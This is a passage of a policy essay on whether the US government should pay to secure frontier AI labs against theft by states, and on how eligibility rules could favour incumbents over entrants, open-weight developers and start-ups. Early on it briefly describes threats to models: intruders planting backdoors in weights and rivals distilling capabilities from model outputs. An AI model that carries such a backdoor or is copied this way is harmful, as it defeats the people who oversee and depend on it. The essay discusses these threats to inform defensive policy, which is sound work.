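# Incumbent favoritism and competition concerns in government-funded security for AI labs

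## Why governments might pay to secure AI labs, and in what forms

Under government-funded security for AI labs, the state would pay for or supply the protection that keeps advanced AI models safe from theft and sabotage by hostile governments. This security support could be money, services, intelligence, technology or secure buildings. It would go to frontier developers (also called labs), companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Backers of the idea, many of them American policy groups, see it as national defense. But a government is unlikely to protect every company that trains a model, so any program has to choose which ones to cover. It would probably cover developers already in the lead when it starts (incumbents), but it might leave out newer or smaller firms trying to reach the frontier (entrants) and developers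 that give their models away.

### Model weights and who would steal them

A modern AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes months on many thousands of specialized chips, but anyone who copies the weights over a data connection has the model without paying to train it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

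Advocates of public support worry mostly about theft by states, especially China. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, a statement to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology, alongside buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. A single theft could erase more of the American lead if that lead is small. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek, cites expert estimates that Chinese capabilities are only seven to ten months behind. The other danger is sabotage, since an intruder who can alter a model's weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a signal the intruder chooses.

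People in this debate often measure a lab's security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels by which attackers a lab's defenses could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
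| SL4 | The most capable states, in routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that no AI training data center had reached SL4, though it thought one could within a few years. The data centers that governments use for classified work are of limited use as a model, because their designers put confidentiality first and did not need the scale and speed that designers of AI clusters put first.

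Attacks also vary widely. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's catalog, which includes unpatched software, bribed employees, job candidates placed by a foreign intelligence service, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It also includes distillation, in which an outsider copies a model's capabilities by training another model on its outputs. This requires no break-in, so locked buildings don't prevent it.

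### Why labs might spend too little

Labs already have a strong reason to guard their most valuable property, so anyone arguing for public money needs to explain why that reason is not enough. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, gives two explanations in an essay published by the Institute for Progress.

The first is an externality: a lab bears only part of the harm from a compromise. Nevo's example is a foreign adversary that plants backdoors for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's peacetime profits. To use invented figures, suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion, and a $300 million security upgrade would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. The upgrade is worth $1 billion to the country as a whole (5% of $20 billion) but only $100 million to the lab (5% of $2 billion), so a lab that considers only its own finances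 will turn it down.

The other argument is that competition discourages labs from spending on security. A lab that spends heavily on it alone has less money and staff time for improving its models, and falls behind rivals that do not. Even if every lab would prefer all of them to be secure, none would want to go first.

Both arguments give reasons to expect too little security, but neither shows that taxpayers should make up the difference. A law requiring every lab to reach a given level of security would also solve the race problem, at least among the firms it covered, and the labs would pay for it. The race argument even counts against funding only some labs, because an unfunded lab would face the same dilemma as before, but against a rival with lower costs.

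Advocates disagree about who should bear the burden of securing labs. CNAS (2025), a report from a defense think tank, recommended that the government work with the private sector to raise security requirements for labs and data centers, which is closer to a rule than a subsidy. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. In its March 2025 submission, the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large AI clusters if companies accepted security requirements. Companies would then gain commercially from improving security instead of being put at a competitive disadvantage.

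A better argument for public supply, found mostly in the details of Nevo's proposal, is that only the government can provide some kinds of protection. No company sells the American intelligence agencies' knowledge of what a foreign service is planning, and Nevo notes that commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced techniques of state attackers. The government has also kept some of its anti-tamper technology to itself. Even a rich lab would have to go without such help if the government did not supply it. The argument does not apply to things that labs can buy, such as guards, ordinary security engineers and much of a building.

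Nevo's evidence that labs underspend on security is weaker than the theory. It consists of two companies' published policies at the time Nevo wrote. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase the ability to cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Two companies are a small sample, and companies can do more than they promise. Even if labs do underspend, the policies cannot show whether the cause is externalities, the race or optimism.

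### The Institute for Progress program

Nevo proposes a national "sprint" of two to three years, under the White House National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The goal, which the essay calls optionality, is for the government to develop the tools for SL5 now so that labs or agencies could adopt them quickly if a model proved important enough to need them. Nevo leaves for later whether adoption would be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory.

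The National Security Agency (NSA) would share code-auditing techniques with frontier labs and the big cloud companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would build tools that rewrite insecure programs and others that prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. The hardware work would cover chips and servers that resist physical tampering, a map of the supply chain down to individual components, and possibly a reserve of critical parts modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Federal agencies would also help screen staff with access to sensitive systems, which has a precedent in nuclear regulation but may require changes to employment law.

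The main expense would be secure data centers. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a capable state's best effort, and that nobody is likely to build one without government support. The plan starts with a feasibility study, followed by small prototypes that run trained models but do not train new ones, and then full-scale SL5 data centers. These data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own them and operate them through public-private partnerships, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

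The last part is continuous testing and warning. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems as a hostile state might, using physical intrusion, deception of staff, insider credentials and unreported software flaws. Intelligence agencies would collect and share information on threats to AI systems, and key industry staff would get security clearances faster so they could receive it.

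Nevo gives no rule for deciding which companies would receive this support. The essay refers to "frontier AI companies" and "strategically important" systems, so the choice would depend largely on who defines those terms.

### Five forms of support

Proposals like these combine kinds of help that work quite differently. For favoritism, it matters most whether the government can keep the help from a recipient's rival, because it can only favor a lab with help that it can withhold from others.

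Published research is the hardest form of support to withhold. If DARPA releases a tool that repairs insecure code, a new entrant can download it as easily as OpenAI can, and so can a hospital or a lab in Shanghai. Larger firms have more engineers to put it to use, which is one reason to support Nevo's request for verification tools that organizations without specialist expertise can run. Secrecy limits access, though, since only licensees get anti-tamper technology that the government licenses, and a firm without cleared staff can't use a classified manual.

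Services to named firms are close to the opposite case. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, works on one lab at a time, and that lab gets most of the benefit. The same is true of tailored threat intelligence and security clearances. An agency can refuse a lab's request, or put it in a queue because few teams can imitate a top intelligence service. For a new entrant, a two-year wait is effectively a refusal.

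Shared facilities serve only those who get space in them, and the operator decides who does. Government users would take some of that space. Nevo would also use the prototype sites as emergency secure space for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. That could help an entrant with an unexpected success, if space had been kept free.

Direct grants and tax relief both give money to the recipient. An agency can reject any grant applicant, while any firm that meets the conditions for a tax credit can claim it. But an ordinary credit is worth little to a young company with no taxable profit. Neither of the Institute for Progress documents relies on cash payments toward a lab's security costs. The closest equivalent is the Special Compute Zones, a kind of grant in the form of permits and power. The zones are for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, so few companies could fill one.

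Information-sharing bodies pass warnings about attacks and software flaws among their members. Warning one more member costs almost nothing, so there is little economic reason to keep an entrant out. Existing members may still want to, because a newcomer could leak what they share and companies dislike describing their own breaches to competitors. Sharing can also carry legal risk. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal forum for such talks lacks the protections that once let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble.

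*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a call by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add AI to the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. The designation gives a sector access to several of these forms of support at once: incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. The group defines the AI sector as organizations that develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems, which appears to cover entrants as well as incumbents. But the designation also guides how agencies ration limited resources, and a small developer could qualify and still be served last.

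### What governments do now

One sentence in the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), already directs defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" so that the private sector can protect its innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The sentence doesn't define "leading" or set a budget. The plan also calls for technical standards for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable states, but those data centers are for military and intelligence use.

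The same passage gives a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that CAISI, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, had helped the two companies find security problems in their AI systems. Both companies then described concrete improvements they had made as a result. CAISI thus provided a service to two incumbents, but this is weak evidence of favoritism because NIST did not explain how CAISI came to work with them and mentioned no developer that asked for help and failed to get it. The work concerned flaws in the systems and ways to measure their security, and the announcement did not mention guarding weights.

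The Action Plan also promised an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called it "a pre-decisional memo" and could give no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still weighing several options and trying not to duplicate what companies already had. The Action Plan describes a center that shares warnings across critical infrastructure sectors, so labs would be only some of its users.

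Two other bodies are easy to confuse with it. One is a separate organization at Kennedy Space Center that took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, as EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced. The other is the federal clearinghouse "Gold Eagle", which grew out of Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 and is now operating. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a system that uses the labs' models to find and patch flaws in other people's software, rather than to secure the labs themselves.

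Congress has come closest to the subject in the annual defense authorization acts. Section 6601 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation states. AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), lists duties for the agency but mentions no money for developers. The guidance may be classified or unclassified, so some of it could be public and some available only to firms with clearances. Section 1513, by contrast, orders security standards for the AI that the Defense Department buys, and Lawfare notes that these will become requirements in the relevant contracts.

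None of these measures creates a program that pays for a private lab's security. Other bills have mostly asked for studies. One House bill, summarized by congress.wiki (2025), would have the NSA prepare a security "playbook" that includes a hypothetical plan for highly secure AI systems under government control. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, calls for a report on the security of model weights and data centers. The defense act for fiscal year 2027 could change this. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) discussed separate House and Senate versions in July 2026, and whether the final text will fund lab security is an open question. The UK has helped through joint testing with CAISI, which provides expertise rather than a grant. It is unclear whether the UK or the European Union has also set aside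 money for lab security.

### Unfair choice, weaker competition, corrupted policy

There is no funded program to examine, so the objections are mostly predictions. They consist of three different claims, all of which people tend to call "favoritism", and each can be true while the others are false.

A complaint of unfair choice is that the government helped one firm but not another in a comparable position, without a good enough reason. For example, if two entrants with equally dangerous models both ask for a red team, and an official picks the one run by a friend, the other has a grievance even though no incumbent gained anything and the market looks the same. Testing such a complaint involves examining the eligibility rule, which determines who may receive support, and the reasons behind it.

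A complaint about competition predicts entrenchment, a lasting rise in the leaders' advantage that does not come from better products. Even an honest selection process can have this effect. If an SL5 facility admitted every developer whose model passed a capability test, and only three incumbents passed, the selection might be fair, but entrants might still find it harder to win customers. The evidence for entrenchment would be prices, market shares and the number of new firms that reach the frontier.

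Critics who complain of corrupted policy are alleging regulatory capture, in which an industry bends public policy toward its own interest and away from the public's. This can happen even if competition survives. For example, incumbents might persuade officials to write a security standard around the buildings they already own, and entrants might later find a cheap way to meet it. The officials would still have written the standard to serve the incumbents rather than the public. Showing capture requires evidence about meetings, lobbying and drafts, and about what the officials would have done without the industry's influence.

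## Deciding which developers qualify for support

Every security support program needs an eligibility rule. A government could choose recipients by how much computing power a developer uses, what its models can do, how much it earns or spends on research, how seriously foreign states threaten it, or whether it already supplies the government. It could also hold a competition for grants, or let officials decide case by case.

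The broadest American offer of support so far leaves officials to choose who receives it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to set up partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's "most cutting-edge" AI. It offers much of what Nevo proposed: threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help vetting staff, research that companies could not do alone, and better physical and cyber security at data centers. But it doesn't define "cutting-edge", explain how a company would apply or set aside any money. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that the agencies turned away would struggle to challenge the decision.

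Legislators have written more exact tests, but most of these are for deciding who must obey a rule rather than who gets help. A developer near a regulatory threshold has reason to stay below it, but would want to be above the same threshold if crossing it brought a free red team. A high threshold spares small firms paperwork in a regulation but leaves them without protection in a support program.

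### Training compute

The most common test in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, and European officials can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier safety, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's law, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

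The main advantage of using compute to decide who qualifies for support is that officials can know it in advance. A developer planning a large training run has to arrange chips and power months ahead, so an agency could start protecting the developer before the model exists. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can also use scaling laws, the observed relationships between training inputs and performance, to predict roughly what a run will produce.

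But compute is a poor guide to which models a thief would want. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and math but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models reason before they answer, and a count of training operations leaves out the computing power they use to do so, which improves their performance. Caputo went further in early 2025 and saw increasing evidence that the era of scaling up pretraining, the first phase of training, was ending. That looks premature, because labs still pretrain very large models, but a compute rule can still miss important ones.

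It is also unclear which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. They worry that companies would exploit such ambiguities to stay just under a regulatory threshold. Applicants for support would exploit them to get over it; for example, an entrant at 8 × 10^25 operations could pass California's threshold by counting a failed run of 3 × 10^25.

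A fixed compute threshold also covers a different group of developers each year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that any expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months, through better algorithms and cheaper computing. Ball worries that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that can't afford to comply. Cheaper computing does bring more firms over a compute threshold, including some far from the frontier, but better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. A government that used a fixed compute threshold to allocate support would pay for more firms every year and still miss some of the most efficient ones.

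### Revenue and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define coverage by company instead of by model. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models and are easier for generalist legislators to track. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

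A company-level rule suits security support in one respect, because spies have to get into a company to reach its models and, once inside, may want things that no model threshold covers. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a foreign adversary steals an algorithmic secret that a developer failed to guard and uses it to build powerful models of its own. Support for the whole company would protect that secret along with the weights.

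Most small firms would fall below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as an advantage, because a lower threshold for regulation would burden start-ups and push the market toward concentration. In a support program, the same concern about concentration would be a reason to lower the threshold. "Plans to spend" would also need a tighter definition. A firm facing regulation has no reason to exaggerate its plans, but a start-up that wants protection could announce a $1 billion budget and never raise the money.

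Revenue is a worse test. It makes sense in California's law, because a company with large sales can afford to comply. But a subsidy that requires high revenue goes to the firms best able to pay for their own guards and engineers. It also excludes a new lab that has raised $2 billion from investors but has not yet sold anything.

### Measured capability

A capability rule bases eligibility on what a thief could do with the developer's model. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill for a security playbook, applies to advanced AI with "critical capabilities" that the NSA director determines would pose a grave national security threat if a hostile state acquired them. Its examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear matters, cyber offense, persuasion, and research and development.

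Basing eligibility on a model's dangerous capabilities comes closest to the purpose of security support, because a small developer with an efficient method could qualify as easily as a rich one. But dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that experts disagree about which dangerous properties matter and how to test for them, and that a model's capabilities are hardest to judge during training. They also fear that basing regulation on capabilities would discourage developers from looking for danger. Basing support on capabilities would encourage developers to look, which is mostly good, but it would also reward them for training their models to do well on the test or for describing their risks in the most alarming terms.

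The bill also gives the NSA director a lot of discretion. The director could add to its list of capabilities, which begins with "such as", and would decide which "prominent" developers to consult. In practice, a capability rule without a published test gives officials about as much freedom as no rule.

### Threat, government contracts and grant competitions

An agency could also protect whichever companies foreign states are targeting. Intelligence agencies have evidence about this that benchmarks don't provide, and a small firm under attack would qualify. But most of the evidence would be secret, so outsiders could not check the decisions. Agencies are also more likely to notice attacks on companies they already watch. A start-up without a security team might never learn that someone had copied its files, and so could not report it.

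Supplier status is much easier to check. The NSA already runs a program of this kind for the defense industrial base (DIB), the companies that supply the Pentagon. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, any company with an active Pentagon contract or subcontract, or with access to the department's non-public information, can get free services. These include a filter on internet traffic, scans for weaknesses in internet-facing systems, non-public threat intelligence and automated attack tests designed for small businesses. The program is about as open as a selective one can be. Hundreds of customers have enrolled, and enrollment can take less than 30 minutes.

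The program exists to protect the Pentagon's information, but a lab's sales to the Pentagon have little to do with how much its weights are worth to a thief. A frontier developer with no defense business and no access to defense information would get nothing. NSPM-11 channels the NSA's part in the new partnerships through the agency's AI security center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, which has a similar focus. The center aims to promote secure AI within national security systems and the defense industrial base, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which also refers more broadly to defending the nation's AI.

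A supplier can also lose its status for reasons unrelated to the threat it faces. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which the military depends. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. The Center for American Progress, a Washington advocacy group that opposes the administration's approach, recounts the government's court fight to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It also lists Anthropic among three American labs with a clear lead, so a supplier rule could exclude a company whose weights are among the most valuable in the country.

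In a grant competition, developers describe what they need to protect and how they would spend the money, and reviewers score them against published criteria. A start-up with no large model can enter, but criteria that award points for "frontier capability" would in effect bring back the capability rule. Competitions are also slow, and they probably favor firms with staff who know how to write proposals.

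The closest thing to this in recent federal policy is Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409, which told the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programs had money for "applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Such grants would pay for tools that find software flaws, so a developer could win one and build an excellent tool without making its own weights any more secure.

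### How Executive Order 14409 designates a model

The most developed American example of official designation is Section 3 of the same order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 governs who gets access to powerful models before their release. It is not a security subsidy, and it gives developers no money, guards or secure buildings. But it does produce a list of important models, and an agency choosing which labs to protect could easily borrow that list. The process works as follows:

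1. A group of agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, develops a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The NSA director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and others.
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
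4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The agencies had 60 days to set this up. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the set of covered models as unknown.

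There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, since developers could train their models to a published test and foreign governments could learn from it what the NSA knows how to measure. But secrecy makes planning difficult. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually would when a federal agency sets a standard. The uncertainty is worse for an entrant deciding whether to spend $500 million on a training run, because it has no model to ask about, as a developer with one in training does, and so could not count on protection when planning.

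The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The lack of an outside check would matter more if the designation carried a benefit. A developer just below the line has little reason to complain when crossing it leads to a 30-day government review, but the loss would be serious if a wrong measurement kept it from getting a secure data center.

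The rules for trusted partners are vaguer still. The order states why they would get early access but not what qualifies them, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that nobody can properly assess who is eligible without established criteria. These partners would mostly use models rather than build them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The missing criteria could therefore lead most directly to favoritism among users. One bank might get months to use the newest model to find flaws in its systems while a competitor waited. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered system in which certain companies get preferential early access to the most capable models.

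Developers could still gain or lose from the process indirectly. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may get closer security collaboration with defense and civilian agencies, in exchange for harder questions about their models and training data. Another law firm's summary, McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, says the designation criteria may affect developers' competitive position and opportunities to work with the government.

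Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. Participation is voluntary on paper, but the government's later actions put this in doubt. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, as the Center for American Progress describes. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases based on unspecified criteria.

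The designation has two more gaps as a way to choose who receives security support. It measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon might not count. It also covers only developers that take part, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a possible gap in the system. The order offers no support, but an agency could still use its selection process to choose who receives support under NSPM-11, a memorandum issued three days later that has no selection process of its own.

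The government's existing partnerships are for testing models rather than guarding them, but they give some idea of whom officials would choose without either document. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships with other companies. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, the government has at least five partners, all prominent and well funded.

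### Five developers under each rule

Suppose five American developers want red teams and space in a secure data center. The first is a large lab that keeps its weights private, and the second is a subsidiary of a big technology company. The third is a new entrant whose models match what the leaders had six months ago. The fourth is an open-weight developer, which publishes its models for anyone to download. The fifth is a start-up of 30 people that has found a much cheaper way to train models but owns few chips. The figures in the table are invented.

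| Eligibility rule | Large closed lab | Big-technology subsidiary | Entrant six months behind | Open-weight developer | Start-up with valuable algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Yes (2 × 10^27) | Yes (10^27) | Yes (3 × 10^26) | Yes (2 × 10^26) | No (10^23) |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes ($15 billion) | Yes (with its parent's) | No ($200 million) | No ($50 million) | No (none) |
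| Research spending above $1 billion | Yes ($12 billion) | Yes ($6 billion) | No ($900 million) | Yes ($1.2 billion) | No ($20 million) |
| Capability above today's frontier line | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes (unreleased model) | No |
| Assessed threat | Yes (known attacks) | Yes (known attacks) | No known attacks | No known attacks | No known attacks |
| Government supplier | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes (small subcontract) |
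| Grant competition | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply |
| Official discretion | Probably | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unlikely |

The large lab and the subsidiary pass every test with a definite answer, so the choice of rule matters only to the other three developers. The entrant passes only the compute test. It misses the spending test by $100 million, although under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording it would pass if it planned to spend $1.1 billion this year. Replacing the American compute threshold with the EU's lower one would not change any result, because the start-up is far below both.

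The open-weight developer has a stronger case for support than the entrant, but that case may not last. Nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, so an official might reasonably ask what the government would be protecting once the unreleased model came out.

The start-up qualifies only as a supplier, because it sells a Navy contractor a small data-analysis tool unrelated to its discovery. The subcontract would get it the NSA's existing services, which are useful but provide much less than a red team that imitates a foreign intelligence agency would.

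How a program combines its tests greatly affects which developers qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute can require several conditions or accept any one of them. A program that required both high compute and high revenue, as California does for its heaviest duties, would support only the lab and the subsidiary. A program that accepted either high compute or a defense contract would support all five, though it would include the start-up by accident. Whether a program requires every test or only one could matter more to entrants than the exact threshold.

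### Protection that arrives too late

If developers qualify for support only once they reach frontier capability, a newcomer will go unprotected while it already has secrets worth stealing. A start-up might discover its training method in January, raise money in the spring, rent chips over the summer, finish training a large model in December and pass the capability test a month later. For that whole year, the method would sit on a few laptops and in a shared code repository. A foreign service that copied it in March could pass it to a lab that already had chips, and that lab might finish training first. Protecting the start-up after it passed the test would not undo the theft.

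The delay is less serious for weights, which aren't finished until training ends. But a secure data center takes years to build, and an agency needs time to vet staff and schedule a red team. If that work doesn't start until a model passes the test, the model will have only ordinary defenses during its most valuable months.

The playbook bill shows how a definition can miss early secrets even when its drafters have considered them. It includes "core algorithmic insights" among the things a thief might take, but only as part of the theft of a covered AI technology or its components. A method probably doesn't count as a component before anyone has used it to build a dangerous model. A better definition would be difficult to write because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, it is hard to say in advance which features would make an algorithm dangerous, and a law describing those features might itself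 reveal secrets.

Whether the entrant ever qualifies depends on whether officials raise the capability line. If they leave it where it is, the entrant qualifies in six months. If they keep raising it to match the best model, an entrant that stays six months behind will never qualify, even after its models surpass those that first qualified the leaders for protection. Officials might raise the line to save money by limiting how many developers qualify. Ball estimates that a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $10 million in a year, so many more developers could reach it. Officials would also have a security reason to raise the line, because a hostile state gains little by stealing a capability it already has. But that reason supports setting the line according to the adversary's capabilities, which may be well behind those of the leading American lab.

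A government can't protect every start-up with a promising idea. Most such ideas fail, and officials would struggle to pick out the few that matter. This is a good reason not to send the NSA's best red team to a company of 30 people, but a weaker reason to deny that company threat warnings or an internet filter, which the NSA already gives to small defense contractors. Executive Order 14409 also lets developers ask about models under development, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's statute covers planned spending. Both would shorten the wait for the entrant, but they wouldn't help the start-up, which has neither a model nor a budget to show.

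### Whether a short list is correct

Many defenders of a selective program would accept all of this and still want a short list. In their view, hostile states want the best models, only a few companies have them, and the government should put its scarce experts where the danger is. A list of mostly incumbents would then reflect the threat rather than favoritism.

The claim that only a few companies build the best models is well supported. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier firms in the United States, which is close to the number of companies with testing agreements, and the Center for American Progress sees a clear lead for only three. The evidence that adversaries go after the leaders is weaker. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* mentions White House statements from April 2026 that Chinese labs had submitted millions of queries to American models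 to replicate their capabilities. This is consistent with adversaries targeting the leaders, but this technique, called distillation, works only on models that outsiders can query. These cases would therefore involve companies with products on the market even if the same adversaries were also trying to hack other developers.

Defense contractors are a partial comparison. The NSA tells them that signing a Pentagon contract makes them an attractive target, and says it has found and fixed active attacks by foreign states among the hundreds of customers of its threat-sharing service. Hostile states evidently attack smaller companies that hold something they want. Those companies hold government secrets, however, and spies may be less interested in a second-tier AI lab.

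A stronger objection to the short list is that a company outside the top five may still have something a hostile state would want. The expert estimates cited by The Cipher Brief put Chinese capabilities seven to ten months behind the American frontier. If that is right, an entrant six months behind the frontier is still one to four months ahead of China, and its weights are worth stealing. They would become more attractive if the government made the leading labs much harder to rob, because a spy who can't get the best model may settle for one that is nearly as good and far less protected. The estimates are rough and the gap keeps changing, so this argument doesn't show that any particular entrant needs help.

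Expert red teams and secure data center space are expensive and scarce, so an agency that spread them across 50 companies would protect none of the companies well. A short list is sensible for that kind of help, as long as officials rank companies by what a thief would gain and revise the list as new developers catch up. This reasoning doesn't apply to cheaper help, such as software tools and threat warnings.

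## When singling out firms for protection is unfair

A short list of recipients may make sense for security and still be unfair to a developer outside it. The fairness objection has four premises:

1. A government should treat comparable firms alike.
2. The developers it leaves out are comparable to the ones it supports.
3. The support is worth money to the firms that get it.
4. No public purpose justifies the difference in treatment.

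Anyone who accepts all four must conclude that the support is unfair, so defenders of selective support have to reject at least one.

### Testing the premises

Equal treatment doesn't require equal results. When a government buys one design of fighter jet, the losing bidders have no complaint if the competition was fair. Similarly, an agency with three red teams and six equally exposed labs could draw lots, and each lab would have the same chance of getting a team. But a government has a stronger duty to treat developers equally than a private donor does, because the excluded developers' taxes help pay for their rivals' protection.

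Whether the excluded developers are comparable depends on what the program is for. If it aims to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states, two labs with the same revenue are not comparable when only one has a model those states lack. The case for treating an entrant six months behind the frontier like a leader weakened in 2026. Francis (2026), in an essay arguing for subsidies to frontier labs, reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable. If China already has a model that good, it would gain little by stealing a weaker one from an American entrant, even if older estimates of China's lag implied otherwise.

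But Francis also describes Fable as a reduced version of Mythos, which Anthropic supplied only to the government and selected cybersecurity customers. The leaders' restricted models may be what a foreign state most wants, and most entrants have nothing like them. A second lab with an equally capable restricted model would be comparable, though, and a start-up with a valuable secret algorithm might be too.

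The support is usually worth something to the recipient, but often less than it costs. The hypothetical $300 million upgrade from earlier would save the lab $100 million in expected losses and everyone else $900 million. If the government pays for it, the lab is only $100 million better off, because it would not have bought the upgrade itself. But if a law requires every frontier lab to install the upgrade, a funded lab saves the full $300 million that an unfunded rival has to spend. Support is therefore worth most to its recipients, and is most unfair to firms that don't get it, when it comes with a security mandate. Some support also comes with conditions. Under the sprint proposed by the Institute for Progress (IFP), labs would have to fix critical red-team findings quickly.

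That leaves the public purpose. IFP (2025) calls the labs' underspending a "clear market failure", which is a reason to help labs, but not yet a reason to help one and refuse another when a theft from either would do as much damage. Scarcity can probably explain why a secure building goes to the lab with the most dangerous model, but not why cheap threat warnings go to five labs but not a sixth.

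### Wealth, profit and hazard

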